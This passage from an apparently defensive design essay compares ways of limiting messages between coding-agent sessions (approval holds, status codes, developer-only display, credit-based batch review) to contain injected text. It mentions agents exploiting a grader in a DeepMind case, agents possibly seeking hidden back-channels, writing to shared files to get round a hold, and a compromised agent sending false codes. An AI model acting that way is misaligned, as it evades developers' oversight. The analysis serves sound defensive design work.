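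They bear on upward messages indirectly. DeepMind's objectors needed to reach someone who could fix the grader. A message to a session that a developer was watching could have done that, but only if the developer read it. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that a group of agents can lack a safety property that its members have. Likewise, a developer who approves B's commands isn't necessarily supervising what A and B do together.

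The argument about back-channels applies only weakly to A. Claude Code's hold is much milder than isolation, because A can still message other bypassing sessions, write to shared files and wait for the developer's approval. A therefore has less reason to look for a hidden channel. It also wouldn't need to break into anything to reach B, because it could write to a file that B reads. It is an open question whether agents try to get around a hold like this.

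### Delivering part of a message

A system could keep some of the value of A's message without giving B's model the full text. It could send only a status, show the text to the developer alone, or collect messages for review.

| Design | Does B learn the column's name? | Does the developer learn of a problem? | Can injected text reach B's model? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Hold each message for approval | If the developer approves in time | If they read the dialog closely | Yes, after approval |
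| Send a status code only | No | They learn that there is one | No |
| Show the text only to the developer | If they pass it on | If they read the text | Only if they paste it |
| Review messages in batches | Later | Later | Yes, after approval |

A status could be one of four codes: finished, failed, waiting or needs a person. If A found that 3,000 payment records match no tenant, it could send "needs a person", and the developer would open A's session to find out why. If A were compromised, it could send the wrong code but not an instruction. This design also suits current agents. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they treat each other as long-lived peers.

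Showing the text only to the developer keeps more of its value as a warning. In both incidents, agents' messages contained signs of trouble that the right people didn't see in time. But more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 14,000 a day, is too many for a person to read, and even Wijk and colleagues needed AI agents to analyse them afterwards. At that volume, another model would have to choose what the developer sees, and injected text could influence that model's choice. If A sent only a handful of messages a day, the developer could read them all.

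Unratified describes a way to review an agent's actions in batches, which could be adapted to messages. An agent gets 20 credits and uses one for a simple action or three for an action that needs more evaluation. When the credits run out, the agent stops until a person has reviewed the log. The limit is meant to catch damage that ten reasonable actions can do in quick succession, which approving each one separately would miss. If A could send B five messages between reviews, the developer would make one decision instead of five and might notice A repeating the same unusual request.

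But such a limit can't stop a single false message from causing harm, and if messages wait for the review, useful news arrives late. If DeepMind's library had released accepted proofs once an hour, honest agents would have had more time before the exploit reached them, but warnings sent in the same batches would also have been late.

Unratified's plan would also measure how much a restriction would disrupt work before imposing it. For the first week, the system logs every stop it would have made but lets the agent continue. Claude Code could do the same with messages it would otherwise hold, recording how many cross between classes and how many would have expired with nobody there to approve them. Holds wouldn't protect the developer's sessions that week, so the test would be safest on sessions that can't reach the live payments service.
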